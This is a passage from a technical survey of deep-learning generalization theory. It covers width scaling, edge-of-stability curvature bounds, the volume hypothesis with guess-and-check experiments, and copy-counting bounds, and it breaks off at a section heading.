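Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested whether practical networks resemble an infinite-width limit in which features still change. They used maximal-update scaling and mostly trained on fresh data. Wide enough networks had nearly the same loss throughout training, gave similar scores to individual test examples and developed similar internal features. They did not find this agreement with the scaling that leads to the kernel limit.

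| Data | Width at which networks came close to the limit |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, five million small images, one pass | 128 channels |
| ImageNet, four passes with heavy data augmentation | About 512 channels |
| Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, one pass | About 4,000 units |

On harder tasks, networks of different widths agreed early in training, and then the narrower ones fell behind. After a fixed amount of training on ImageNet and Wikitext-103, the loss closely followed C·h^(−β) + D, where h is the width and C, β and D are fitted constants. The exponent β differed between the tasks and was clearly not 1, the value that theories of small corrections to the mean-field limit predict.

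In these experiments, averaging the predictions of several narrow networks still gave a higher loss than using one wide network, so most of the narrow networks' disadvantage was in their average prediction and not in the variation between them. In a simpler model with a constant kernel, Vyas and colleagues traced this to the kernel's eigenvectors. The kernels of narrower networks had almost the same eigenvalues as those of wider networks, but more of the target function lay along eigenvectors that gradient descent is slow to fit.

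The difference from Geiger and colleagues' results probably comes from the training data. They trained their networks to fit a small dataset, so the networks differed mainly in their predictions between the training examples. With fresh data, wider networks improve mainly by fitting the task better in the available time. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) notes that the infinite-width limit overestimates performance when the total data is large compared with the model.

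Vyas and colleagues also trained networks repeatedly on 200,000 images. The training loss still depended on width at the largest widths they tried, but the wide networks' test results agreed closely. When they added noise to half the labels in a set of 50,000 images, this agreement disappeared, and some averages of narrower networks did better than averages of wider ones.

### When extra width helps, does nothing or hurts

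*How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (Girardin, Troiani and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen in a model of feature learning, a network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. Such a network computes a quadratic function of x, given by a d × d matrix whose rank is at most h. Limiting the width therefore limits the number of directions the network can use. Weight decay becomes a penalty on the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, which also favours low rank.

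The labels come from a quadratic function with many directions of decreasing importance, plus noise. Its i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−a), with a > ½. With d inputs and a fixed output layer, P = hd. The table shows how the excess error changes with width when weight decay is weak and n is well above d but well below d². The last column gives values for d = 400, n = 8,000 and a = 1.25, ignoring constant factors.

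| What extra units do | Excess error | Range of widths in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Learn further directions of the target | Falls as h^(1 − 2a) | Up to about 3 |
| Fit label noise | Rises as P/n | About 3 to 20 |
| Shrink the directions that fit noise | Falls as n/P | About 20 to 66 |
| Have almost no effect | Flat | Above about 66 |

The peak comes at the interpolation threshold, where P is about n. In this example, the error at the best narrow width is lower than at any large width. With fewer examples, the two errors can be of the same order, and which is lower depends on the constants. With tuned weight decay, the error falls as width grows until the network is wide enough for the data, then stays flat at a level that no other method could improve by more than a constant factor. Choosing the best width, or removing the weakest directions after training a wide network, achieves nearly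 the same error.

In this model, limiting a network's width can therefore serve the same purpose as an explicit penalty. This makes the averaging experiments harder to interpret, because narrowing a network adds noise from its starting weights but can also keep it from fitting noise in the labels. The formulas describe the weights that minimise the training objective and were derived using non-rigorous methods from statistical physics. Girardin and colleagues found that the formulas' predictions closely matched the results of networks trained by gradient-based methods on Gaussian inputs, but they do not expect the exact exponents to carry over to realistic deep networks.

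## How large step sizes restrict wide networks

Theories of gradient descent often assume very small steps. Practical training uses larger ones, which prevent gradient descent from settling at some solutions that fit the training data. For networks with one hidden layer, this leads to a bound that does not contain the width h, although its strength depends on where the inputs lie.

### The stability condition

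Suppose the loss depends on a single weight w and is the parabola ½cw², where c is the curvature. The gradient is cw, so a step of size η changes w to

w − ηcw = (1 − ηc)w.

The weight approaches the minimum at zero only if 1 − ηc lies between −1 and 1, which requires c to be below 2/η. With a step size of 0.1, this limit is 20. If c is 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so w jumps across the minimum but ends up closer to it. If c is 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so w ends up further away. If c is exactly 20, w alternates between two points.

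Near a minimum, a network's loss is roughly a bowl whose curvature differs between directions. Gradient descent acts on each principal direction separately, so the most curved one determines whether training can settle there. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bowl that has curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. Gradient descent converges in both directions with a step size of 0.09 but diverges in the more curved direction with a step size of 0.11.

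The sharpness of the loss is its largest curvature, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent with step size η can settle at a minimum only if the sharpness there is at most 2/η. Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the next one, raises this limit to 3.8/η at the common momentum coefficient of 0.9.

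### The edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on the full training set and found that the largest curvature kept rising until it reached 2/η. One experiment used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, two hidden layers of 200 units and a step size η of 0.01, so the limit was 200. When the curvature passed 200, the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction, and the loss briefly shot up. But training did not diverge. The curvature stayed at or just above 200 while the loss continued to fall unevenly. They named this regime the edge of stability.

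The step size limited the curvature. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size partway through training, the curvature immediately rose until it reached the new limit. In a standard convolutional network trained with almost infinitely small steps, the curvature rose from 6.3 to 2,228. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function with the same behaviour and proved that training from a large region of starting points ends with a curvature just below 2/η.

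The limit may matter less for very wide networks. Cohen and colleagues found that the curvature rose less in wider networks, and in the kernel limit it does not rise. With stochastic gradient descent, the curvature does not settle at a particular value, but larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. With cross-entropy, the curvature usually drops at the end of training because the margins grow, so a network can then have both low curvature and large weights. The results below are for squared error. Cohen and colleagues do not claim a link between curvature and generalization.

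### From low curvature to a path norm

Low curvature restricts the function that a network computes. For example, suppose we train the network f(x) = uvx on one example, x = 1 with answer y, using half the squared error as the loss. At any perfect fit, uv = y and the largest curvature is u² + v², which is at least 2|y|. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent can therefore settle only if |y| is at most 10.

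The same argument works for a network with one output and h hidden units,

f(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ max(uⱼ·x − bⱼ, 0),

where c and the bⱼ are constant offsets. Suppose the network fits every training example. The curvature in any direction is then the average, over the examples, of the squared rate at which the output changes in that direction. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so the largest curvature is at least the squared length of the average gradient of f. Each unit contributes two squares to that length, one from its outgoing weight and one from its incoming weights and offset. Replacing each pair of squares with twice the product gives

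largest curvature ≥ 1 + 2 Σⱼ gⱼ |vⱼ| ‖uⱼ‖.

The 1 comes from the offset c. The factor gⱼ depends on the data:

gⱼ = pⱼ² · eⱼ · √(1 + ‖x̄ⱼ‖²),

where pⱼ is the share of training examples for which unit j is on, eⱼ is their average distance from the boundary where the unit switches off, and x̄ⱼ is their average input. Since the largest curvature is at most 2/η,

Σⱼ gⱼ |vⱼ| ‖uⱼ‖ ≤ 1/η − ½.

The left side is a path norm that weights each unit j by gⱼ. With a step size of 0.1, this norm is at most 9.5, however many units the network has. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry proved the first limit of this kind in 2021 for networks with a single input. Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, extended it to many inputs. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*,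 removed the requirement that the network fit the training data perfectly. Without that requirement, the right side gains a term equal to r + 1 times the root-mean-square training error, where r is the largest input length.

Width can still affect the limit through the step size η. At ordinary starting weights, a unit's average output, before multiplication by its outgoing weight, does not shrink with width, so the squared length of the average gradient grows in proportion to the width h. A wider network may then need smaller steps to avoid diverging at the start, which raises the limit 1/η. Liang, Qiao and colleagues avoided this by capping the length of the gradient, which made a difference only in the first ten passes. In the mean-field scaling, the curvature falls as 1/h while the step size grows as h, so the limit on the path norm is the same at every width.

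### The rescaling objection

Many researchers have proposed that flat minima, where the curvature is low, generalize better than sharp ones. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that the same function can have different curvatures depending on the weights that represent it. In the tiny network above with y = 1, the weights (1, 1) have curvature 2 and the weights (10, 0.1) have curvature 100, yet both compute f(x) = x. Rescaling the layers of any ReLU network in this way can make the curvature arbitrarily large, so a sharp minimum can generalize as well as a flat one. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still treats this as a critical limitation of the flat-minima hypothesis.

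The path-norm limit still holds despite this objection because it relies only on a lower bound on curvature. Rescaling can raise the curvature without limit, but it cannot push it below 1 + 2 Σ gⱼ|vⱼ|‖uⱼ‖, since neither gⱼ nor |vⱼ|‖uⱼ‖ changes. Therefore, only low curvature restricts the function. For this reason, Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues call a function stable if at least one setting of the weights that computes it is stable. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) instead changes the measure, multiplying a layer's curvature by its squared weight norm so that the effects of rescaling cancel.

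Dinh and colleagues also made a broader objection, which these results do not resolve. The same network can be described with different parameters, and a suitable choice makes any given minimum flat or sharp. Weight normalisation, for example, writes each weight vector as a length times v/‖v‖, so enlarging v leaves the function unchanged but makes the loss flatter with respect to v. Which minima are stable depends on the parameters that gradient descent adjusts, so the limit would have to be proved again for such a network.

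### One input dimension

When the input is a single number, the graph of the network's function is a line with kinks, and |vⱼ|‖uⱼ‖ is the size of the change in slope at unit j's kink. A bound on the weighted path norm therefore limits the total change in slope, most strictly in the middle of the data, where gⱼ is largest. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this limit to study training on noisy labels in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*.

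Gradient descent cannot settle at a perfect fit to noise unless its steps are tiny. Suppose n inputs are evenly spaced and the labels are pure noise of size s. Neighbouring inputs are about 1/n apart, so a function that passes through all the labels has slopes of order sn. Its slope must change by about that much at roughly n kinks, so its total bending is of order sn². For gradient descent to settle at such a function, the step size must be at most of order 1/n², however wide the network is.

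For larger steps, they proved that the generalization gap is at most of order n^(−2/5), ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof uses a cover of the functions with limited bending. At accuracy ε, the logarithm of the cover's size is about ε^(−1/2), so the gap is at most about ε + ε^(−1/4)/√n. Choosing ε = n^(−2/5) balances the two terms. The result holds only where gⱼ is not too small, which for uniformly spread inputs includes the middle two thirds of the range.

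If the network also fits the noisy labels at least as well as the true function does, its squared distance from the true function is at most of order n^(−4/5). This is the best possible rate for functions with limited bending. No kernel method, including a network in the kernel limit, can do better than n^(−2/3) in the worst case. Qiao and colleagues did not prove that gradient descent reaches a solution that fits the labels this well, but it did in their experiments.

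These bounds hold even for networks with far more units than training examples. Step size plays the role that classical theory gives to width. Small steps allow overfitting, while very large steps keep the network from curving enough to match the true function. In experiments, the error fell and then rose as the step size increased.

### Many input dimensions

The guarantee becomes much weaker as the input dimension grows. For inputs spread uniformly over a d-dimensional ball, Liang, Qiao and colleagues proved that the gap is at most of order n^(−1/(2d+2)). They also proved that low curvature alone cannot guarantee a gap smaller than order n^(−2/(d+1)). Even at this faster rate, halving the gap in ten dimensions takes about 45 times as much data.

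The weakness comes from the factor pⱼ² in gⱼ. A unit that is on for 1% of the examples has pⱼ² = 0.0001, so it can have very large weights while adding little to the curvature. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, and flat boundaries in exponentially many directions can each cut off a small cap containing a few examples. A network can use one unit per cap to fit the noise in those examples, which Liang, Qiao and colleagues call neural shattering.

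They observed it in a network with 2,048 units trained on 512 noisy examples of a linear function in ten dimensions. With a step size of 0.9, the curvature hovered around the limit of 2.2, and each unit was on for at most about 10% of the examples. The mean squared error was 1.1, about equal to the noise variance. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, the error was 0.055. Weight decay favours solutions with a small ordinary path norm, in which every unit counts fully, however rarely it is on. For such solutions, the gap shrinks as n^(−1/4) in any number of dimensions.

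### Low-dimensional data and data on a sphere

Real inputs do not fill a ball evenly. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) considers inputs spread over several m-dimensional balls inside a d-dimensional space. It proves that the generalization gap shrinks at least as fast as about n^(−1/(2m+4)), a rate that depends on m and not on d. If the inputs lie on a line, for example, a unit's boundary crosses the line at a single point, so the unit can isolate a few examples only at the line's two ends.

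Their experiments supported this. For inputs on 20 lines, the error fell at nearly the same rate in 10 dimensions as in 500. In 50 dimensions, a network trained on noisy labels had an error of 0.07 when the inputs lay on 20 lines. When they lay on a sphere, the network fitted the noise and its error was 1.02. The results for handwritten digits were more like those for the lines. With 30,000 MNIST images and noisy labels, the network resisted fitting the noise for tens of thousands of steps, while with random Gaussian inputs it fitted the noise quickly.

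The guarantee no longer holds when the inputs lie on a sphere. A flat boundary can separate any one point on a sphere from all the others, so a network can give each example its own unit. Changing that unit's weights affects only one of the n terms in the average loss, so the curvature stays low. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues proved that a network with at most n units can fit any labels between −1 and 1 with a largest curvature of at most 1 + 3/n. Such a network is stable for almost any step size below 2, even if the labels are random.

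This construction needs the offsets bⱼ. Without them, every boundary passes through the centre of the sphere, and if the inputs are uniformly spread, each unit is active for about half the examples. The gap then shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4).

### Convolutional networks

Inputs to image networks are often scaled to similar lengths, which puts them close to a sphere, yet the networks generalize well. Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, offer an explanation for networks with one convolutional layer whose outputs are averaged over all positions. Each filter sees only small patches of the input, so gⱼ depends on the patches rather than whole images. If an input is a random point on a high-dimensional sphere, any patch of a few coordinates lies close to zero. The patches are therefore packed closely together, so a filter can isolate very few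 of them. For a fixed patch size and large d, the gap shrinks as about n^(−1/6).

The guarantee fails if filters can isolate single patches. Suppose every patch has norm at most 1, and every example with a non-zero label contains a patch of norm exactly 1 that appears nowhere else in the training set. A network with at most n filters can then fit any labels at low curvature, as is possible for data on the sphere.

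Patches of natural images seem hard to isolate. Liang, Singh and colleagues found that three directions account for 90% of the variance of 3 × 3 patches from CIFAR-10, whereas whole images need more than 100 directions to reach the same share. They trained a convolutional and a fully connected network of equal width on CIFAR-10 images with noisy labels. The curvature stayed near 2/η in both networks, but only the fully connected one fitted the noise.

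The table compares the proved rates, ignoring constants and logarithms. None depends on the width, so the rates are consistent with a gap that stays flat as the network widens but do not imply that it falls.

| Network and inputs | The bound on the gap shrinks as | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, one input, middle of the range | n^(−2/5) | 6 times as much |
| Fully connected, ten-dimensional ball | n^(−1/22) | 4 million times as much |
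| Fully connected, several lines | n^(−1/6) | 64 times as much |
| Fully connected with offsets, sphere | No guarantee | – |
| Convolutional with small patches, high-dimensional sphere | About n^(−1/6) | About 64 times as much |

### Effective width collapse

Random noise in training can also restrict a wide network, even when the steps are very small. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) studies one-hidden-layer networks in the mean-field scaling, trained by stochastic gradient descent with weight decay and added Gaussian noise. Its result describes an infinitely wide network at the end of training, in the limit where first the steps and then the added noise shrink to zero. The result assumes that the distribution of the weights converges as the noise vanishes.

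In this limit, the incoming weights and offsets of all units line up along a finite number of directions. ReLU units that share a direction switch on and off together, so they act as a single unit. The infinitely wide network therefore computes the same function as a network with at most 2Q − 1 units, where Q is the number of ways a flat boundary can split the training inputs into two groups. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar call this effective width collapse. In one of their experiments, 1,000 units with two inputs collapsed onto a few directions.

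They explain that this limit alone does not guarantee generalization. The limit, 2Q − 1, grows with the number of examples. For inputs in general position, it is 2n − 1 for n examples in one dimension, but about 5 × 10²³ for 1,000 examples in ten dimensions, far more than the number of units in any real network. Even a modest number of units allows a large set of functions, because the slopes between the kinks can be arbitrarily steep.

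Weight decay provides a more direct route to a bound. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar proved that the slope of the learned function is at most

2(d + 2) + 2 · (average squared label) / (strength of weight decay).

A limit on the slope gives a generalization bound that does not depend on width. But when d is above 2, the complexity of functions restricted only by their slope shrinks as slowly as n^(−1/d), so this bound is also weak for high-dimensional inputs.

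## Whether the optimiser is needed: how many weight settings generalize

Small norms, low rank and low curvature matter only if the weight settings that fit the data differ widely in how well they generalize. If most of them predict new data well, almost any method of finding one will work. The volume hypothesis is that, among settings with low training error, those that generalize well take up far more volume in the space of all weights than those that don't. Neyshabur and colleagues assumed the opposite in 2014.

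### Guess and check

The simplest way to test the hypothesis is to remove the optimiser. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew every weight at random between −1 and 1, and repeated this until the network classified all its training examples correctly. This procedure, which they named guess and check, does not favour any of the networks that fit over the others, so any tendency to generalize must come from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

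Guess and check is feasible only for tiny training sets, because random guesses match n labels from two categories with probability 2⁻ⁿ. That is one in 65,536 for 16 examples and about one in four billion for 32. Chiang and colleagues therefore used between 2 and 32 images from two categories of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Their network was LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. Some settings of these weights fit the training images but misclassify 10,000 test images. The random networks that fitted the training images nevertheless did much better than linear models, and about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Wider random networks also did better than narrower ones.

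These results depend on the method of comparison. Chiang and colleagues rescaled each layer to a fixed norm, sorted the networks by training loss, and compared only those with similar losses. They noted that without the sorting, stochastic gradient descent "would perform much much better", because most random networks that fit the training data have a higher loss. Reaching a low loss is part of what an optimiser does, so the comparison leaves out some of its contribution.

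For larger training sets and more categories, Chiang and colleagues used other gradient-free methods, such as changing one weight at a time and keeping the changes that helped. The resulting networks also generalized about as well as those trained with stochastic gradient descent. But these methods search step by step from a starting point and do not sample weight settings in proportion to their volume, so Chiang and colleagues did not count the results as direct support for the hypothesis.

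### Separating width, depth and gradient descent

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights had put gradient descent at a disadvantage. They produced 2,000 LeNets by guess and check and 2,000 by stochastic gradient descent, all fitting the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Guess and check had an average test accuracy of 82.8%. Stochastic gradient descent reached 83.6% from starting weights between −1 and 1, but 96.3% from the smaller, standard starting weights.

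Large starting weights produce large scores, so the cross-entropy is almost zero as soon as the network classifies every example correctly. The gradient then nearly vanishes, and training stops while the margins are still small. The size of the weights does not affect guess and check, because multiplying a whole layer by a positive number does not change a ReLU network's classifications. Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks that guess and check had found, which already fitted all their training examples. Further training still improved test accuracy in almost every case.

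They then varied the width of a fully connected network, a small residual network and LeNet. The tasks were to distinguish 0 from 7 in MNIST and birds from ships in CIFAR-10, with at most 32 training images. Even the narrowest networks could fit any labelling of so few images. With gradient descent, wider networks had higher test accuracy in every case. With guess and check, accuracy hardly changed with width, apart from a slight rise among the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10. The probability that a random network fitted the training images did not change with width.

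This conflicts with the benefit of width that Chiang and colleagues had reported for random networks. Peleg and Hein traced the difference to how the scores were rescaled. Dividing them by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms affects wide and narrow networks differently, so losses are not comparable across widths. When they instead divided by the steepest slope of the network's function on the data, random networks with the same loss did worse as width increased. The average accuracy over all random networks that fitted, which needs no rescaling, stayed about the same as width increased.

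Adding layers lowered the accuracy of random networks, and the accuracy of trained networks fell or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the harm from depth to the architecture, and the benefit of width to gradient descent. They limit the conclusion about depth to small training sets.

Narrow networks can represent good solutions too. When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest network on 400 examples, it still fitted them all and generalized much better. The weights it found also fit a small subset of those examples, but gradient descent does not find them when the network is trained on only that subset. Peleg and Hein ask whether a different optimiser could find such solutions, which would make the extra width unnecessary.

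### Larger training sets

Guess and check cannot show what happens with hundreds of examples, but there are other ways to estimate volumes. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so the number of settings is finite. They ran a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. They estimated how many settings have each combination from how strongly the walk had to avoid it for all combinations to be visited equally often. A single estimate took up to 645 hours.

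The table gives their test accuracies on MNIST for a convolutional network followed by a hidden layer of 64 or 128 units. The wider version has about 152,000 weights, twice as many as the narrower one. The figure for random sampling is the most common test accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training set.

| Training images | Units | Random sampling | Gradient descent, full training set | Stochastic gradient descent |
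|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 30 | 128 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 58.0% |
| 300 | 64 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 300 | 128 | 68.7% | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| 600 | 64 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| 600 | 128 | 77.1% | 89.0% | 87.3% |

As the training set grew from 30 to 600 images, stochastic gradient descent's lead over random sampling fell from 27 to 7 points in the narrower network and from 27 to 10 in the wider one. The optimiser therefore seems to matter most when data are scarce, which is the only situation that random sampling can test.

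In these experiments, doubling the width of the hidden layer also helped random sampling, adding about two points on MNIST, but on Fashion-MNIST the changes were +1.7, −0.1 and +0.8 points. Stochastic gradient descent usually gained more than random sampling, while full gradient descent gained less on MNIST. The accuracy of stochastic gradient descent in the narrower network varied by 4 to 8 points between runs, so we cannot tell from these figures how much of the benefit of width comes from the optimiser.

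Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, estimated volumes with a method from molecular simulation. On four tasks, the most common settings with low training loss generalized at least as well as those found by stochastic gradient descent. But this advantage was smaller in wider networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that it disappeared in one case. The strongest evidence for the volume hypothesis thus comes from narrow networks, where good generalization is less puzzling.

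A large volume also does not guarantee good predictions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) measured how far a trained network's weights could move in 500 random directions before the training loss rose above a threshold. Networks trained with some wrong labels did occupy less volume than networks trained on only correct labels, as the hypothesis predicts. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) also found smaller volumes for networks that memorise their training data without generalizing.

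But Fan and colleagues took networks trained on much more data and measured their volume using only a small training set. These networks fitted the small set and had far better test accuracy than networks trained on it alone, yet they occupied less volume. The best solutions can therefore occupy too little volume for random sampling to find. Adding data makes them easier to find because it shrinks or removes the larger regions around worse solutions.

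### Counting the copies of a small network

Guess and check draws random weights until the network fits the training set. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that this method generalizes if a small network, called the teacher, could have produced the labels. Let p be the probability that a large network with random weights computes exactly the same function as the teacher. Such a network always fits the training set, so guess and check rarely needs many more than 1/p draws. The network it returns therefore comes from a list of about 1/p networks, all drawn without looking at the data.

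This turns the problem into one about a finite set of functions. A network whose test error is above ε classifies n training examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). The chance that any of the 1/p networks does so is at most about e^(−εn)/p. This is small once n is well above ln(1/p)/ε. The exact condition is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the test error is below ε if

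n > ( ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ) ) / ε.

To estimate p, suppose each weight can take Q values, one of which is zero, and all are equally likely. Take a teacher with one output, no offsets and one hidden layer of h₀ units. A network with h units computes the same function if h₀ of its units copy the teacher's and the others have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes dh₀ + h weights. The incoming weights of the silenced units can have any values, so there are at least Q^(d(h − h₀)) copies of the teacher, and

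ln(1/p) ≤ (dh₀ + h) ln Q.

A function that needs fewer units leaves more weights free, so more weight settings compute it. Choosing weights uniformly, unlike choosing functions uniformly, therefore favours functions that a small network can compute.

Suppose the images have 784 pixels and the teacher has ten units. If the large network also has ten units, dh₀ + h is 7,850. With 1,000 units, the network has a hundred times as many weights, but dh₀ + h is only 8,840, so the number of examples needed rises by about 13%. With 100,000 units, the number of examples needed is nearly 14 times as high as with ten. The guarantee is still weak in absolute terms, because ensuring a test error below 10% with 1,000 units takes about 490,000 examples if each weight has 256 possible values.

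In deeper networks, silencing a unit requires more restrictions, because its output goes to every copied unit in the next layer. About h₀h weights per layer must have particular values. In many practical networks, each unit has its own scaling factor, and setting that factor to zero silences the unit. This reduces the number of restrictions to about h₀² + 2h per layer. In both cases, the number of restrictions grows linearly with h. Buzaglo and colleagues proved similar results for convolutional networks, with channels in place of units.

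The argument requires a narrow teacher that labels every example correctly. If no network much smaller than the large one can do this, h₀ is close to h and the bound is little better than one based on the total number of weights.

### Continuous weights and corrupted labels

If the weights are continuous, a random network has zero probability of containing an exact copy. Buzaglo and colleagues handled this for networks with one hidden layer by assuming a margin. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) extended the argument to deep ReLU networks by counting approximate copies, in which each copied weight can vary slightly.

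They also silence the extra units differently. An extra unit always outputs zero if its offset is close to the most negative value allowed and the weights on its inputs from the copied units are close to zero. Its outgoing weights can then take any value, because they only multiply zero. In a layer with h² weights, about h₀h are restricted and the rest are free.

Suppose a network with h₀ units in each of ℓ₀ hidden layers matches the true function to within τ/2. Madhow and Wang draw a network with h units in each of ℓ hidden layers at random from all those that fit the n training examples to within τ. Its error, the probability of missing the true value by more than τ on a new input, is with high probability at most of order

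h₀ℓ₀hℓ / n.

This leaves out logarithms and a factor proportional to the number of inputs and outputs. The ℓ₀ appears because a deep network can amplify small changes in its weights, so the copied weights can vary less.

For h₀ = 10, ℓ₀ = 2, h = 1,000 and ℓ = 3, the numerator is 60,000. In a bound based on the VC dimension, it would be about 6 million, the network's two million weights multiplied by its depth. But the 60,000 omits large factors. For weights of at most 1, 784 inputs between 0 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.001, the logarithm and a small correction for depth raise it to about 2.4 million, even before the factor for inputs and outputs is included.

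The bound still doubles when the width doubles, and it is smallest for a network barely wider than the small one. It therefore explains why excess width harms generalization far less than the number of weights suggests, but not why extra width helps. Madhow and Wang see this limited harm as a reason to use large networks, because nobody knows in advance how small a network could represent the true function, and choosing one that is too wide does less harm than choosing one that is too narrow.

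They also proved a bound for training sets with wrong labels, which the random network has to fit as well. An earlier result for deep networks with noisy labels covered only binary weights. Suppose an adversary changes m of the n labels by a limited amount. The proof adds a narrow spike to the small network's function at each corrupted example. Each spike takes four ReLU units and is so narrow that other training inputs almost never fall inside it. Counting the copies of this enlarged network gives an error of order

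ℓ₀h(h₀ℓ + m) / n.

If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, more data cannot bring the bound below ℓ₀h times that share. With h = 1,000 and ℓ₀ = 2, one wrong label in 2,000 is enough to make the bound vacuous, though the actual error may be much lower.

### Where random sampling fails as width grows

In some problems, extra width does make random sampling worse. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves this for matrix factorisation, when the task is to recover a low-rank matrix W = VU from a few measurements.

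To see why, suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has top row (1, 2), lower left entry 3 and a missing lower right entry. If the hidden layer has one unit, W has rank one, so any factorisation that fits the three known entries makes the missing entry 2 × 3 = 6. With h units, each entry is a sum of h random products. As h grows, the four entries behave increasingly like independent Gaussian numbers, so the three known ones contain almost no information about the fourth. Guess and check then fills in the missing entry with a random number.

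Alexander and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinite width, guess and check predicts what was not measured no better than chance. Gradient descent from small starting weights provably does better because it tends towards low rank. The theorem also covers nonlinear activations, provided that reversing the sign of an activation's input reverses the sign of its output. ReLU lacks this property because its outputs are never negative, so entries in the same row remain correlated at any width.

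Greater depth improves random sampling in the same model. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, so it is close to rank one. This helps when the matrix to be recovered also has rank one. Peleg and Hein found the opposite effect of depth for image classifiers, so whether the architecture's bias helps depends on the task.

The theorem on width is compatible with the bounds from counting copies because those bounds require n to be large compared with h₀h, whereas the theorem keeps n fixed while h grows. The example does show that a guarantee for random sampling cannot, in general, be independent of width. Image classifiers probably avoid such a collapse because similar images produce correlated outputs even in an infinitely wide random network, so the training labels still contain information about new images. This fits Peleg and Hein's finding that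 accuracy under guess and check stayed about the same as width grew.

### Soft preferences

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that established theory already accounts for this behaviour. One can allow a model to represent almost any function but favour the simpler ones that fit the data, instead of limiting which functions it can represent. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias, and it also works in models other than neural networks. For example, a polynomial of very high degree can fit pure noise, but with a penalty that increases with the degree of each term, it also fits simple data smoothly.

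A standard bound makes this precise. Before seeing the data, give every function f in a countable set a share p(f), with the shares adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the set then satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

If N functions have equal shares, ln(1/p(f)) is ln N, as in the usual bound for a finite set. With unequal shares, the bound depends on p(f) rather than on the size of the set. A network that can fit random labels, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, can still have a good guarantee on real labels if the function it learns from them has a large enough share.

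The bound holds for any choice of shares, so it does not explain why trained networks tend to compute functions that suit real data. Counting copies partly explains this, since random weights automatically give larger shares to functions that small networks can compute. Pakman and colleagues consider this bias towards simplicity more fundamental than the volume hypothesis. Whether a solution generalizes depends on the test data, so they think the large volume of generalizing solutions explains little.

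Fan and colleagues give a possible reason for Wilson's view that larger networks can be more strongly biased towards simple functions. If one minimum is twice as wide as another in every direction of weight space, it has 2^P times the volume, where P is the number of weights. Adding weights therefore greatly increases the volume of a wide minimum relative to a narrow one. However, the total volume of each kind also depends on how many minima there are, and there may be far more narrow ones.

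Guess and check takes both effects into account, and it gives this argument little support. If extra width strengthened the architecture's bias towards functions that generalize, random networks that fit the training data should generalize better as they get wider. Peleg and Hein found almost no improvement, Pakman and colleagues found an improvement of at most about two points, and in matrix factorisation generalization gets worse.

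Wilson doubts the importance of the optimiser's randomness in particular, and the evidence is more favourable to him on this point. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, both stochastic gradient descent and gradient descent on the full training set beat randomly sampling weights in every comparison. The full-training-set version did at least as well as the stochastic one in 16 of 18 comparisons, so random batches were not what made training better than random sampling.

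## Bounds based on compressibility and on the rank of learned features

The bound with unequal shares p(f) is tight when the learned function has a large share, but we have to fix the shares before seeing the data. A natural choice is to give larger shares to networks that take less information to describe. The bound then grows with the information needed to describe the trained network, however many weights it has. It improves with width only if wider trained networks take less information in total to describe.

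### A network that fits in k bits

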